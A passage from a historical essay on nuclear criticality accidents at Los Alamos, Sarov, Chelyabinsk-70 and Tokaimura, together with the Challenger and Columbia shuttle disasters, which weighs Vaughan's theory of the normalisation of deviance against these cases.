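Schreiber's report ended with seven recommendations, several of which addressed the fact that nobody in the room had objected. On 21 May, objecting would have meant interrupting the laboratory's leading expert in front of his colleagues. Schreiber recommended that experimenters plan any new assembly in detail well ahead and send the plan to several responsible people, any one of whom could veto it or ask for clarification. He also recommended that one or more observers attend, with the duty of stopping anything they considered hazardous.

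He asked for a complete account of each assembly, possibly with a spoken commentary on a wire recorder (an early form of tape recorder) and a film or automatic still camera. New assemblies should never become routine, something to be "run through before lunch". The laboratory should also keep a file on every assembly, both to guide later ones and to justify lifting restrictions on assemblies known to be safe.

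He also proposed a continuous campaign to keep everyone aware of the danger, and perhaps rotating the work among several people. He would have moved experimenters to another job "as soon as a person ceases to be nervous about the work".

A laboratory that followed Schreiber's advice would lose people at about the time they became good at the job. Malenfant's first recommendation, written fifty years later, is nearly the opposite, since he thinks the operators' experience and diligence matter most. He also holds the operators finally responsible for safety, which fits awkwardly with his charge that management was negligent. Schreiber had just seen the most experienced man in the laboratory make a fatal mistake, and he also proposed vetoes and observers so that safety would no longer depend on one person's skill. The two recommendations can be combined if skilled people keep doing the work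 but somebody else has the power to stop them.

Los Alamos adopted something similar. Paxton (1983), in *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site*, describes the guidelines that followed the accident. The laboratory banned handling nuclear material directly in any arrangement that could go critical, intentionally or accidentally. No experiment could begin without detailed operating procedures that management had reviewed and approved. One person monitored safety, but any crew member could stop the experiment if its safety was in doubt. Schreiber would have given that power only to designated observers. Paxton does not mention any rule about nerves.

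### A quarter of a mile

The larger change was to put more distance between people and the experiments. A memo written soon after the accident, quoted in The New Yorker, recommended remote controls and "more liberal use of the inverse-square law". Radiation from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so someone twice as far away gets a quarter of the dose. Graves, at about one metre, received roughly 360 rem. At a quarter of a mile, or about 400 metres, the same burst would have given him around 0.002 rem, and the air and walls in between would have reduced that further.

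Schreiber went on to the Bikini tests, then came back to lead the group that set up the remote system. The first assembly building, called a kiva after the round ceremonial chambers of the Hopi people, stood a quarter of a mile up the canyon from its control room. In his interview, Schreiber said the early television cameras were big and clumsy but quite reliable. The crew set up the experiment by hand, locked the gates as they left, and pushed the parts together from the control panel while watching on television.

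Paxton explains that the laboratory chose to protect its staff with distance and simple machines, rather than with heavy walls and mechanical hands or complicated robots that copied human dexterity. This was on condition that an operator could always reverse a step. The laboratory also decided that gravity was the most reliable safety mechanism. On the machine called Topsy, a hydraulic lift raised the core from below into a fixed block of reflector, so the core would drop away if the lift failed. In Slotin's arrangement, the movable part of the reflector was above the core, so gravity would pull it towards the core.

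Work at the kiva began in April 1947 with tests that stayed below critical. One of them was meant to tell the military whether a store of bomb cores would be safe if the roof fell in. Schreiber's group borrowed what he called the world's stockpile, about 21 cores by his recollection, and moved up to ten at a time on a remotely controlled cart into a concrete vault that held others. They worked in twelve-hour shifts for three days, and the cores never came close to critical. Staff still took some measurements by hand in a mock-up of a bomb that Slotin had designed, as long as the assembly stayed far below critical.

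Schreiber had worried in 1946 that under remote control, with no person there to knock the assembly apart, a burst might grow into a real explosion and do as much harm to people despite the shielding. He therefore recommended remote operation only with devices guaranteed to stop the reaction in the shortest possible time.

### Later accidents, far from the core and beside it

The remote machines soon had accidents of their own. The 2000 edition of Stratton's review describes one on 18 April 1952 with Jemima, a cylinder built from uranium plates. The experimenters had brought its two halves together with nine plates and then with ten. Two people independently made the same mistake in their calculations and decided that eleven would be safe. The operating regulations required a graph of the readings, which would have clearly shown that eleven was too many, but nobody had drawn one. The assembly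 went past prompt critical and produced five times as many fissions as Slotin's burst. Nobody received any radiation, and the uranium was undamaged.

Jemima's operators broke a written rule, and the evidence for this is far stronger than any evidence that Slotin broke one. They were unharmed because the laboratory had placed them out of range of the radiation.

Godiva, the burst machine, also had two accidents. It was a bare sphere of uranium, and its operators worked a quarter of a mile away. They began each burst by searching for the control settings that would make the sphere exactly critical. The search was slow because few stray neutrons were available to start a chain reaction. To speed it up, the operators usually first went about 70 cents above critical, 30 cents short of prompt critical, to produce more neutrons. On 3 February 1954 someone apparently added more reactivity by mistake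 before a chain reaction had started, and the sphere went 15 cents past prompt critical. It produced about six times as many fissions as a normal burst.

On 12 February 1957 the operators were aiming for about 80 cents, which left a smaller margin than in 1954. They had just moved a large mass of graphite and polyethylene close to the sphere for an experiment, and it either reflected more neutrons than they had allowed for or slumped nearer. The sphere went 21 cents past prompt critical. The metal at the centre came close to melting, and Godiva was beyond practical repair. The burst released as much energy as 1.7 pounds of high explosive, nearly all of it as heat. About 1.4 per cent, equivalent to 0.024 pounds of explosive, went into movement that could do damage. The destructive explosion Schreiber had feared did not happen, although the burst produced forty times as many fissions as Slotin's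 accident.

Godiva produced well over a thousand safe bursts, a far longer record than Slotin's, and still had two accidents. The staff stayed safe because the laboratory had prepared for control to fail. Geer, Koontz and colleagues calculated in *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility* that distance, with some shielding, would protect staff even from an accident of 10<sup>19</sup> fissions, more than three thousand times as many as in 1946.

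Paxton judged the system by its record of no deaths or disabling radiation injuries from critical assembly work in 35 years. The arithmetic that weakens Slotin's clean record as evidence of safety applies to this one too. Stratton's review lists seven accidental excursions in critical experiments at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1962. Seven harmless outcomes cannot by themselves rule out a one in three chance of harm next time. But the physics explains this record, because the dose at a quarter of a mile can be calculated. The excursions also differ from Slotin's successes because each time something had gone badly wrong and the protection worked.

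Schreiber told Zeilig that after the change "we had no more criticality deaths or injuries". This is true of the experiments but not of the whole laboratory. In December 1958, a criticality accident at Los Alamos killed an operator when someone switched on a stirrer in a tank of plutonium-rich liquid. Paxton noted in his foreword to the 2000 review that safety practices, rather than shielding or distance, were supposed to protect the operators there.

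| Accident | Where the people were | Fissions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotin, Los Alamos, 1946 | Beside the core | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | One death |
| Jemima, Los Alamos, 1952 | At remote controls | 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | None |
| Sarov, 1953 | In a separate control room | about 10<sup>16</sup> | Small doses on entering afterwards |
| Godiva, Los Alamos, 1954 | A quarter of a mile away | 5.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | None |
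| Godiva, Los Alamos, 1957 | A quarter of a mile away | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | No significant doses |
| Sarov, 1963 | Beside the core | about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Two cases of radiation sickness |
| Chelyabinsk-70, 1968 | Beside the core | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | Two deaths |
| Sarov, 1997 | Beside the core | about 10<sup>19</sup> over 6.5 days | One death |

Distance predicts the harm in these cases much better than the number of fissions does. Sarov and Chelyabinsk-70, which were Soviet and later Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, also had remote controls. In the 1953 accident at Sarov, an operator working alone, against regulations, fitted 5 mm stops where the plan called for 10 mm, and the two halves came too close. The burst melted part of the plutonium core, but the operator was in the control room. He and his supervisor received only about 1 and 1.6 rad, when they went in to look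 two hours later.

Remote control protects people only while they stay away from the machine, and somebody has to build and adjust it. The Sarov accident of 11 March 1963 happened during such an adjustment. The machine was meant only for assemblies that staff had already checked on another one. The facility's chief and its operations engineer skipped that check and assembled a plutonium core with a lithium deuteride reflector. Two days later, with the core still in place, they tried to adjust the lifting mechanism using unauthorised attachments, and the assembly closed while they stood beside it. The automatic shutdown did not work because its detectors were off. The two men ran to the control room, where the chief pressed the button to lower the table. They received about 370 and 550 rem and became ill, but both recovered and went back to work.

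The phrase "unapproved shortcut" fits this case much better than Slotin's. The procedures existed, and the investigators found that the two people in charge of the machine had grossly violated them.

At Chelyabinsk-70 on Friday 5 April 1968, two specialists stayed after normal hours to repeat an assembly that had gone well during the day, this time with a polyethylene ball inside the hollow uranium core. The senior man expected the ball to have little effect. They had left the lower half of the reflector much too high after the earlier run, and the instrument that would have warned them was switched off. The rules required a third specialist in the control room, but nobody was there. The senior man lowered the heavy upper half of the reflector with an overhead hoist while his colleague guided it by hand, so, as in 1946, people were next to the core as the reflector came down. The assembly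 went critical, and the two men died 3 and 54 days later. The investigators blamed "overconfidence and haste", noting that both men had theatre tickets for that evening. They also blamed managers and radiation safety staff for too little supervision.

Schreiber's advice to move people on once they stop being nervous looks wiser after 1968 than it may have in 1946. His idea of using a file of past assemblies to relax the restrictions looks less safe, given a 1997 accident at Sarov. On 17 June that year, an expert working alone and without the required paperwork tried to rebuild an assembly that had worked in 1972. He took the dimensions from the original logbook but copied the outer diameter of the copper reflector as 265 mm instead of 205 mm. While he was adding another piece of copper to the oversized reflector, the piece dropped into place, and he died within three days.

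## The Challenger launch and the idea of the normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from the Challenger accident, which did not centre on a lone expert. The American space shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Burning gas had escaped through a rubber seal in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals for more than four years and had discussed it in official meetings before successive launches.

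### Damage to the seals, 1977 to 1985

Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each "field joint" between cases, with putty in front to keep hot gas away from them. Similar rings sealed the joint between the cases and the nozzle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which William Rogers chaired, reported in 1986 that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

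In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint should have tightened, but it opened by as much as 1.3 mm, so the second ring might lose contact with the metal and stop working as a backup. Thiokol did not expect significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed, and wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos that his branch chief signed and sent to superiors, and the Commission found no reply to them. NASA later adopted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

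After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 1.3 mm. This was the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Thiokol suspected that small holes in the putty had focused the gas into a jet, and began testing other ways of applying the putty. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the third flight, and the O-rings on that flight were undamaged.

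In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring could not serve as a backup once pressure had opened the joint. They reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA required such systems to survive a failure, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still treated the second ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

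Two joints came back with erosion in February 1984. By then Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 2.3 mm of rubber, and had shown in the laboratory that a ring with 2.4 mm missing would still seal. Marshall's problem report concluded from this margin of about 5 per cent that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". In later tests, rings still sealed with up to 3.2 mm missing.

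One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the damage more frequent. Before each flight, technicians forced air into the joint to see whether the rings leaked. Putty could hold the air back and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure left more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, but more than half did once the pressure there reached 200. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent as the pressure rose. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection. They kept the higher pressure because it guaranteed that a ring that passed the check could seal. That may have been a reasonable trade-off, but it meant engineers came to expect burnt rings as a result of careful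 preparation.

The flight of January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the seals at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, blackened the grease behind them, and for the first time heated a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but that the condition, though "not desirable", was "acceptable". An 18-page briefing at Marshall covered the effect of temperature, but the single chart that reached the top-level review did not include it.

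That June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. Its primary ring had lost 4.3 mm, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.8 mm. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, but he waived it before every later flight. The constraint formally barred further flights until somebody solved the problem or showed that it would not recur.

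Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failed prediction for the nozzle had not cast doubt on the similar one for the field joints. He answered that the prediction assumed the ring would seal. The nozzle's leak check had used only 100 pounds of pressure, so the putty could have hidden a bad ring, whereas the field joints were already tested at the full 200. This explanation was coherent, but it also meant that a result well outside the limits had led to a change in the leak check while the shuttle kept flying.

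Some of Thiokol's engineers no longer accepted such explanations. Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of 31 July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with the word "HELP!" In December the company asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When Rogers asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

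### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). In Thiokol's bench tests the year before, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real booster, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

On the evening before launch, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. According to testimony to the Commission, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger and he could not. Somebody else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

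The participants compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. (It is about 1 in 250 without a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.) The Commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. The figures were available that evening, but neither organisation had put them together.

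George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something like the veto Schreiber had wanted for reviewers at Los Alamos. Its managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and were away for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation.

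Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show that its motors were ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues tried instead to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. They had let the burden of proof be reversed, and Lund said he did not notice this until days later.

When Thiokol came back on the line with its new advice, a manager at Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, and nobody spoke. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) points out that the people at Marshall and Kennedy did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, while the engineers did not know that many people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch. When Challenger took off the next morning, its seals were at about 31°F.

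### How a risk becomes normal

Vaughan expected to find ordinary misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers" who ignored the danger. But when she read the original documents in the National Archives, she found that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and had consistently followed it. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, appeared in 1996 after about nine years' work, according to *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996).

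Vaughan uses "normalized" to mean that engineers examined evidence that the boosters were not performing as predicted and "reinterpreted it as acceptable and non-deviant". The process starts with a signal of danger, such as the burnt ring of November 1981. Engineers investigate, settle on a cause and officially judge the risk acceptable. The next flight returns without damage, which seems to confirm both the explanation and the judgement. When damage recurs, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none. If it is somewhat worse, they test how much worse it could safely get, and they widen the tolerance. Vaughan considers the 1981 decision the critical one because the later ones built on it.

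Vaughan's *System Effects* (2005), a chapter on NASA's two shuttle disasters, describes three patterns of information that made the danger hard to see. Some signals were mixed, because a damaged flight was followed by one with less damage or none. Others were weak, because engineers attributed them to unusual conditions. Thiokol, for example, partly blamed the damage of January 1985 on the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which nobody expected to recur soon. By the middle of that year the signals had become routine, as nozzle damage appeared on nearly every flight and began to seem normal.

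Vaughan gives three causes for the pattern, starting with the culture of the group that worked on the boosters. The shuttle was experimental, and every mission produced anomalies in many of its parts, so one more did not alarm the group. Over the years the group also came to believe firmly in its backup ring. In the ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), she also blames the professional culture that engineers absorb in training. At NASA this meant that engineers had to support their arguments with numbers, which helps explain why Boisjoly's evidence of blackened grease persuaded so few people.

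The "culture of production" came from outside the group. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would carry cargo like a bus and more or less pay for itself, so the schedule governed everyone's work. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but not to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating.

Vaughan calls the remaining cause structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding anything. Before every launch the boosters went through a four-stage Flight Readiness Review, in which specialists were supposed to attack each other's analyses. One stage involved 150 people, but all of them depended on the booster group for their information, and each stage passed on a shorter and more confident version of the group's conclusion. NASA's safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation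 they were checking, and could not run their own tests.

### Breaking rules and following them

In popular use, normalisation of deviance usually means getting away with breaking rules. Southern Utah University's *Normalized Deviance*, a workplace safety handout, defines it as workers repeatedly getting away with "a deviation from established procedures". Columbia Magazine describes the deviations as departures from safety protocols, even though the same article quotes Vaughan on how consistently NASA followed its procedures.

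In Vaughan's account of Challenger, the deviance was the technical gap between how the seals should have behaved and how they did behave. The risk from this gap became normal. The engineers documented it, tested it, presented it to reviewers and obtained signatures for it. Vaughan thinks the rules made matters worse, because people who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. On the evening before the launch, the engineers stopped arguing once they had gone as far as the procedure allowed.

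Vaughan goes too far when she writes that the participants were "conforming to all the rules". The Commission found that Marshall had not reported the launch constraint to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, as NASA's rules required, and that the 1981 erosion never entered Marshall's tracking system. Officials also processed the 1983 waiver outside the board that normally handled such changes. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell their superiors. But these were mostly failures of reporting. Thiokol and NASA made the central decision, to keep flying with damaged seals, openly and many times. Headquarters received a detailed history of the damage in August 1985 and did not stop the flights.

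Vaughan also defines the term more loosely in some places than in others. Her 2005 chapter allows for an act that people first see as deviant and later accept because it turned out well, and its examples include drug use in sport and the fraud at Enron. This broader definition is close to the popular meaning, but the Challenger evidence supports the narrower one much better.

### Feynman on past success

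The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was more interested in what was wrong with the reasoning than in why it had seemed sensible. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lower ones. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

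Estimates also varied among the engineers. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Management again gave 1 in 100,000. Solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring this below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

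The shuttle's record before Challenger could hardly settle the matter. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the arithmetic used for Slotin's runs, that rules out only a risk above about 12 per cent per flight. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, 24 safe flights would still have had a 79 per cent chance. The shuttle had flown 135 times by its retirement, with two losses. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

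Feynman's main complaint was that the earlier flights had not really been successes. Erosion showed that the joint was working in a way nobody fully understood, so it might behave even worse next time. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next. Officials had claimed "a safety factor of three" because the erosion was only a third as deep as the erosion that made a test ring fail. Feynman replied that if an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for cracks.

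He also objected to the calculation behind the limits, which was based on a curve fitted to data on a similar material. The measurements ranged from half to twice the values on the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible even if the rest of the model was right.

Vaughan's theory is compatible with Feynman's remark that officials "fooled themselves", since it explains how a large group of competent people could do so together. The two differ on management. Feynman thought managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether to outsiders or to themselves, while Vaughan puts much more of the blame on the political bargain that created the schedule.

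### Columbia

Among many changes after Challenger, NASA improved its records of anomalies, let engineers attend every stage of the readiness review, and gave astronauts a part in the final decision to launch. It also created a central safety office, but did not give it the direct authority over all safety work that the Commission had recommended. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again.

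In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Heat entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and seven more people died. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had repaired the tiles and treated the problem as maintenance. A few days after the accident the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing, but the mission manager had refused, in some cases because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels.

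The official investigation listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes, and concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of Challenger. These findings strongly support Vaughan, but they aren't independent of her, because she worked on the investigation's staff as a researcher and writer. Although the facts about the foam don't depend on her theory, the board's decision to describe them as the normalisation of deviance very probably does.

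### Criticisms of the theory

Hindsight is the obvious difficulty with the idea. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, observes that people seem to find early warning signs after every major accident. Vaughan agrees that flying with damaged seals looked deviant only to outsiders, and only afterwards. But she worked backwards from a disaster, which cannot show how often engineers accept an anomaly and turn out to be right.

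Some people objected in advance, Ray in 1977 and Boisjoly six months before the launch, so the danger was visible before the accident. Feynman also looked at the main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger, and found that NASA had relaxed the rules for their turbine blades in much the same way as those for the seals. At first, NASA required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it would use the engine in flight. Later it dropped the doubling and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already seen cracks. It then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. The pattern was therefore present even where nothing had failed. It can go on for years without causing an accident, as it did with the engines, which makes it a poor predictor of accidents.

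Other critics think "deviance" is the wrong word. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that pressure to save money and effort pushes all work towards the edge of what is safe, so this shift is ordinary and can happen without anyone doing something they think is wrong. Sidney Dekker calls it drift and stresses that each step makes sense to the people who take it. Erik Hollnagel goes further and argues that most work goes well because people make everyday adjustments, since no written procedure fits every situation.

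Vaughan has largely accepted this point, and her later research supports it. She spent long periods watching air traffic controllers, who constantly adapted national rules to their own airspace. When three radar facilities in New England had to merge, controllers helped redesign a control room in which they could not hear each other, and they redivided the airspace. She credits this improvisation with keeping flights safe.

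Her comparison also suggests that adapting a procedure is likely to be dangerous when people find out late whether the change worked. Controllers see the result quickly, and colleagues nearby can object at once. The booster engineers could not observe the seals in flight and learned what had happened only when somebody took the joint apart, sometimes weeks later. By then, a safe landing had made the result look acceptable.

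The looseness of the term is harder to defend. *Adverse Moral Selection* describes how the ethicist John Banja applied it to healthcare, where it covers serious breaches of standards that continue for years until they no longer seem wrong. A nurse who skips a required check and an engineer who signs an analysis of erosion are doing different things that need different remedies. Stricter enforcement might stop the nurse but would have done little about the engineer, who had the required paperwork. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) brought together research on the idea in high-risk industries. But the review is qualitative, and the theory most lacks a count of how many accepted anomalies got worse and how many stayed harmless, along with evidence of whether anyone could have told them apart beforehand.

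### How well the theory fits Slotin

Slotin's accident fits Vaughan's account best in two ways. His earlier runs had reassured Schreiber, who also took the observers' silence as agreement, much as Marshall's managers did when nobody answered their last question. But Thiokol's engineers were silent because they had argued for hours and lost, whereas most of the people in Slotin's laboratory were silent because they had not noticed the unsafe method.

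The theory fits Slotin's accident much less well on the step it is named for, in which people come to accept a deviation as normal. At NASA, engineers studied a burned seal and officials decided in writing that the damage was acceptable. Nobody has found a record that Slotin's screwdriver slipped on an earlier run, or that anyone at Los Alamos measured such slips and declared a certain number tolerable. Daghlian's death was a much clearer warning than a burned seal, and the laboratory responded with new rules. Structural secrecy could not have weakened a review of Slotin's demonstration, because nobody submitted a plan for review. On the culture of production, the Bikini tests kept the laboratory busy, but no deadline required a demonstration that afternoon.

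Vaughan's broader version, in which success makes a deviant act seem normal, comes closer to describing Slotin's accident. But it still requires that somebody first thought the method deviant, and the evidence for that is thin, consisting of an unsourced warning from Fermi and remarks Schreiber made much later. Godiva, at the same laboratory, is a better match. Its operators routinely went close to prompt critical to save time, and three years after their first accident they were aiming even closer when they wrecked the machine.

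## The written shortcut at the Tokaimura fuel plant in 1999

It is hard to name a rule that Slotin broke, but workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, exceeded a written limit. On 30 September 1999, they put nearly seven times the limit of 2.4 kg of uranium into a tank, and two of them died. Some of the shortcuts behind the accident were already years old, and the company had written them into its manual.

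JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, ran the plant. Most of the uranium it processed was for ordinary power stations and contained no more than 5 per cent uranium-235, the form that fissions most easily. It also occasionally prepared uranium with 18.8 per cent uranium-235 in a small separate building, for an experimental reactor called Joyo. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent three experts to the site that October, and its *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999) puts the building's use at about two months a year.

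### The licensed method and the tank

JCO had to deliver the Joyo uranium dissolved in nitric acid. Under its 1984 licence, workers were to dissolve the raw powder in a special vessel, purify the solution, turn it back into a solid in a precipitation tank, bake that into a purer powder and dissolve it again. They could handle up to 2.4 kg of uranium at a time at this enrichment, less than half the smallest amount that could go critical.

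Most of the vessels had a second protection, their shape. The full report on the accident by Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, *ウラン加工工場臨界事故調査委員会報告* (1999), gives a maximum width of 175 mm for a column. A column that narrow loses so many neutrons through its sides that the solution cannot go critical, however much of it there is. The precipitation tank was 450 mm wide, so only the 2.4 kg limit kept it safe. The designers made it that wide because they needed room for stirring and the quality of the powder depended on how the crystals formed.

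The tank's size gave some protection as long as workers used it for its intended purpose. The solution meant for it was weak, so one batch took up 53 of its roughly 100 litres and a second would not have fitted. But the finished product was about eight times as strong, so a batch filled only 6.5 litres and the tank could hold fifteen batches.

On 29 September three workers began dissolving the purified powder in steel buckets instead of the dissolving vessel. According to the 2000 edition of Stratton's review, this saved about an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site* reports that it cut the time from three hours to 30 minutes, citing a man named Ogawa who had seen workers use the buckets for four or five years. The workers then had to mix several batches. They poured the solution through a funnel into the precipitation tank, although JCO's manual specified a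 narrow storage column. The column's drain was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product bottles. The tank had a stirrer and was much easier to empty.

They put in four batches that day and two more the next morning. At about 10:35, as one man stood on steps pouring in the seventh and another held the funnel, the tank went critical, almost certainly past prompt critical. It held 16.6 kg of uranium in about 45 litres of solution. The solution was only 28 cm deep in the tank, but would have stood nearly two metres high in a column of the maximum width. The tank's cooling water jacket also acted as a neutron reflector. Clefs CEA's *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), from the magazine of the French atomic energy commission, explains that the same 16.6 kg would not have gone critical without that water.

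This accident lasted nearly twenty hours, whereas Slotin's was over in less than a second. The first burst probably produced between 4 and 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> fissions. Bubbles then made the solution less dense and slowed the reaction, but it kept picking up again as they cleared, and the cooling water carried the heat away. The accident produced 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> fissions in total, about 800 times as many as in 1946. JCO staff stopped the reaction early the next morning by breaking open a cooling pipe outside the building and forcing the water out of the jacket with argon gas.

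The man holding the funnel died 82 days after the accident, and the man pouring died after 210. The third worker, who had been at a desk a few metres away, spent almost three months in hospital and survived.

### How the departures built up

JCO's licence never included the mixing step. The state corporation that ran Joyo wanted each lot of about 40 litres to have a uniform concentration, and JCO agreed without applying to change the licence. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, published by a citizens' group critical of the nuclear industry, explains that a uniform lot needed one laboratory test instead of one for every batch, and each test took several days.

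A 40-litre lot of the finished solution contained 14.8 kg of uranium, about six times the 2.4 kg limit for one batch, so a whole lot could not be mixed in one vessel without exceeding the limit. At first JCO avoided the problem by mixing the solution in small bottles, pouring a tenth of each into each of ten others. Marks showed where the bottles could safely stand. Once JCO began mixing whole lots in the storage column, the column's shape was the only protection left.

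| What JCO did | When it began | In JCO's manual? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolved purified powder in buckets | Fiscal year 1992 | Yes |
| Dissolved raw powder in buckets | Fiscal year 1995 | Yes |
| Mixed six or seven batches in the storage column | Fiscal year 1995 | Yes |
| Mixed seven batches in the precipitation tank | 29 September 1999 | No |

(A Japanese fiscal year runs from April to March, which is probably why Clefs CEA dates the two bucket changes to 1993 and 1996.)

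JCO was already departing from its licence before workers began using buckets. In its licence application, the company said that workers would finish one batch, from dissolving to precipitation, before starting another. According to the plant's records for 1 and 2 February 1988, workers dissolved three more batches before finishing the first.

JCO's safety committee discussed the working methods on 8 September 1995 and heard a report that they differed from those in the licence but posed no criticality problem. JCO then produced two sets of minutes, and the set for external use left out the discussion of the building. This is the strongest evidence that people at JCO knew they were departing from the licence. In Vaughan's account of NASA, by contrast, the information got lost without anyone hiding it.

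The committee was probably right about the physics. A bucket held one batch, and the column could not go critical with seven, so these shortcuts broke the licence without bringing the uranium close to critical. But they made it ordinary to put six or seven batches in one vessel, so that by 1999 moving the mixing from the column to the tank could look like just a change of container.

Workers had been dissolving powder in buckets for more than three years before the manual included the practice. The IAEA dates the revised procedure to November 1996, while the copy that the Nuclear Safety Commission describes is from 27 October 1997. The IAEA learned that workers had followed the new procedure "several times" before the accident.

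Accounts differ on who approved it. The NRC (2000), the American nuclear regulator, says that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved it without the safety management division. Clefs CEA says that the company's safety group approved both bucket changes. This may refer to the 1995 committee, which accepted the practice without signing the manual. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999) is closer to the NRC's version, since it faults JCO for not requiring approval from the head of safety management or the chief nuclear fuel technician. All agree that JCO never asked the government. JCO's spokesmen told reporters that they knew the regulator would have refused.

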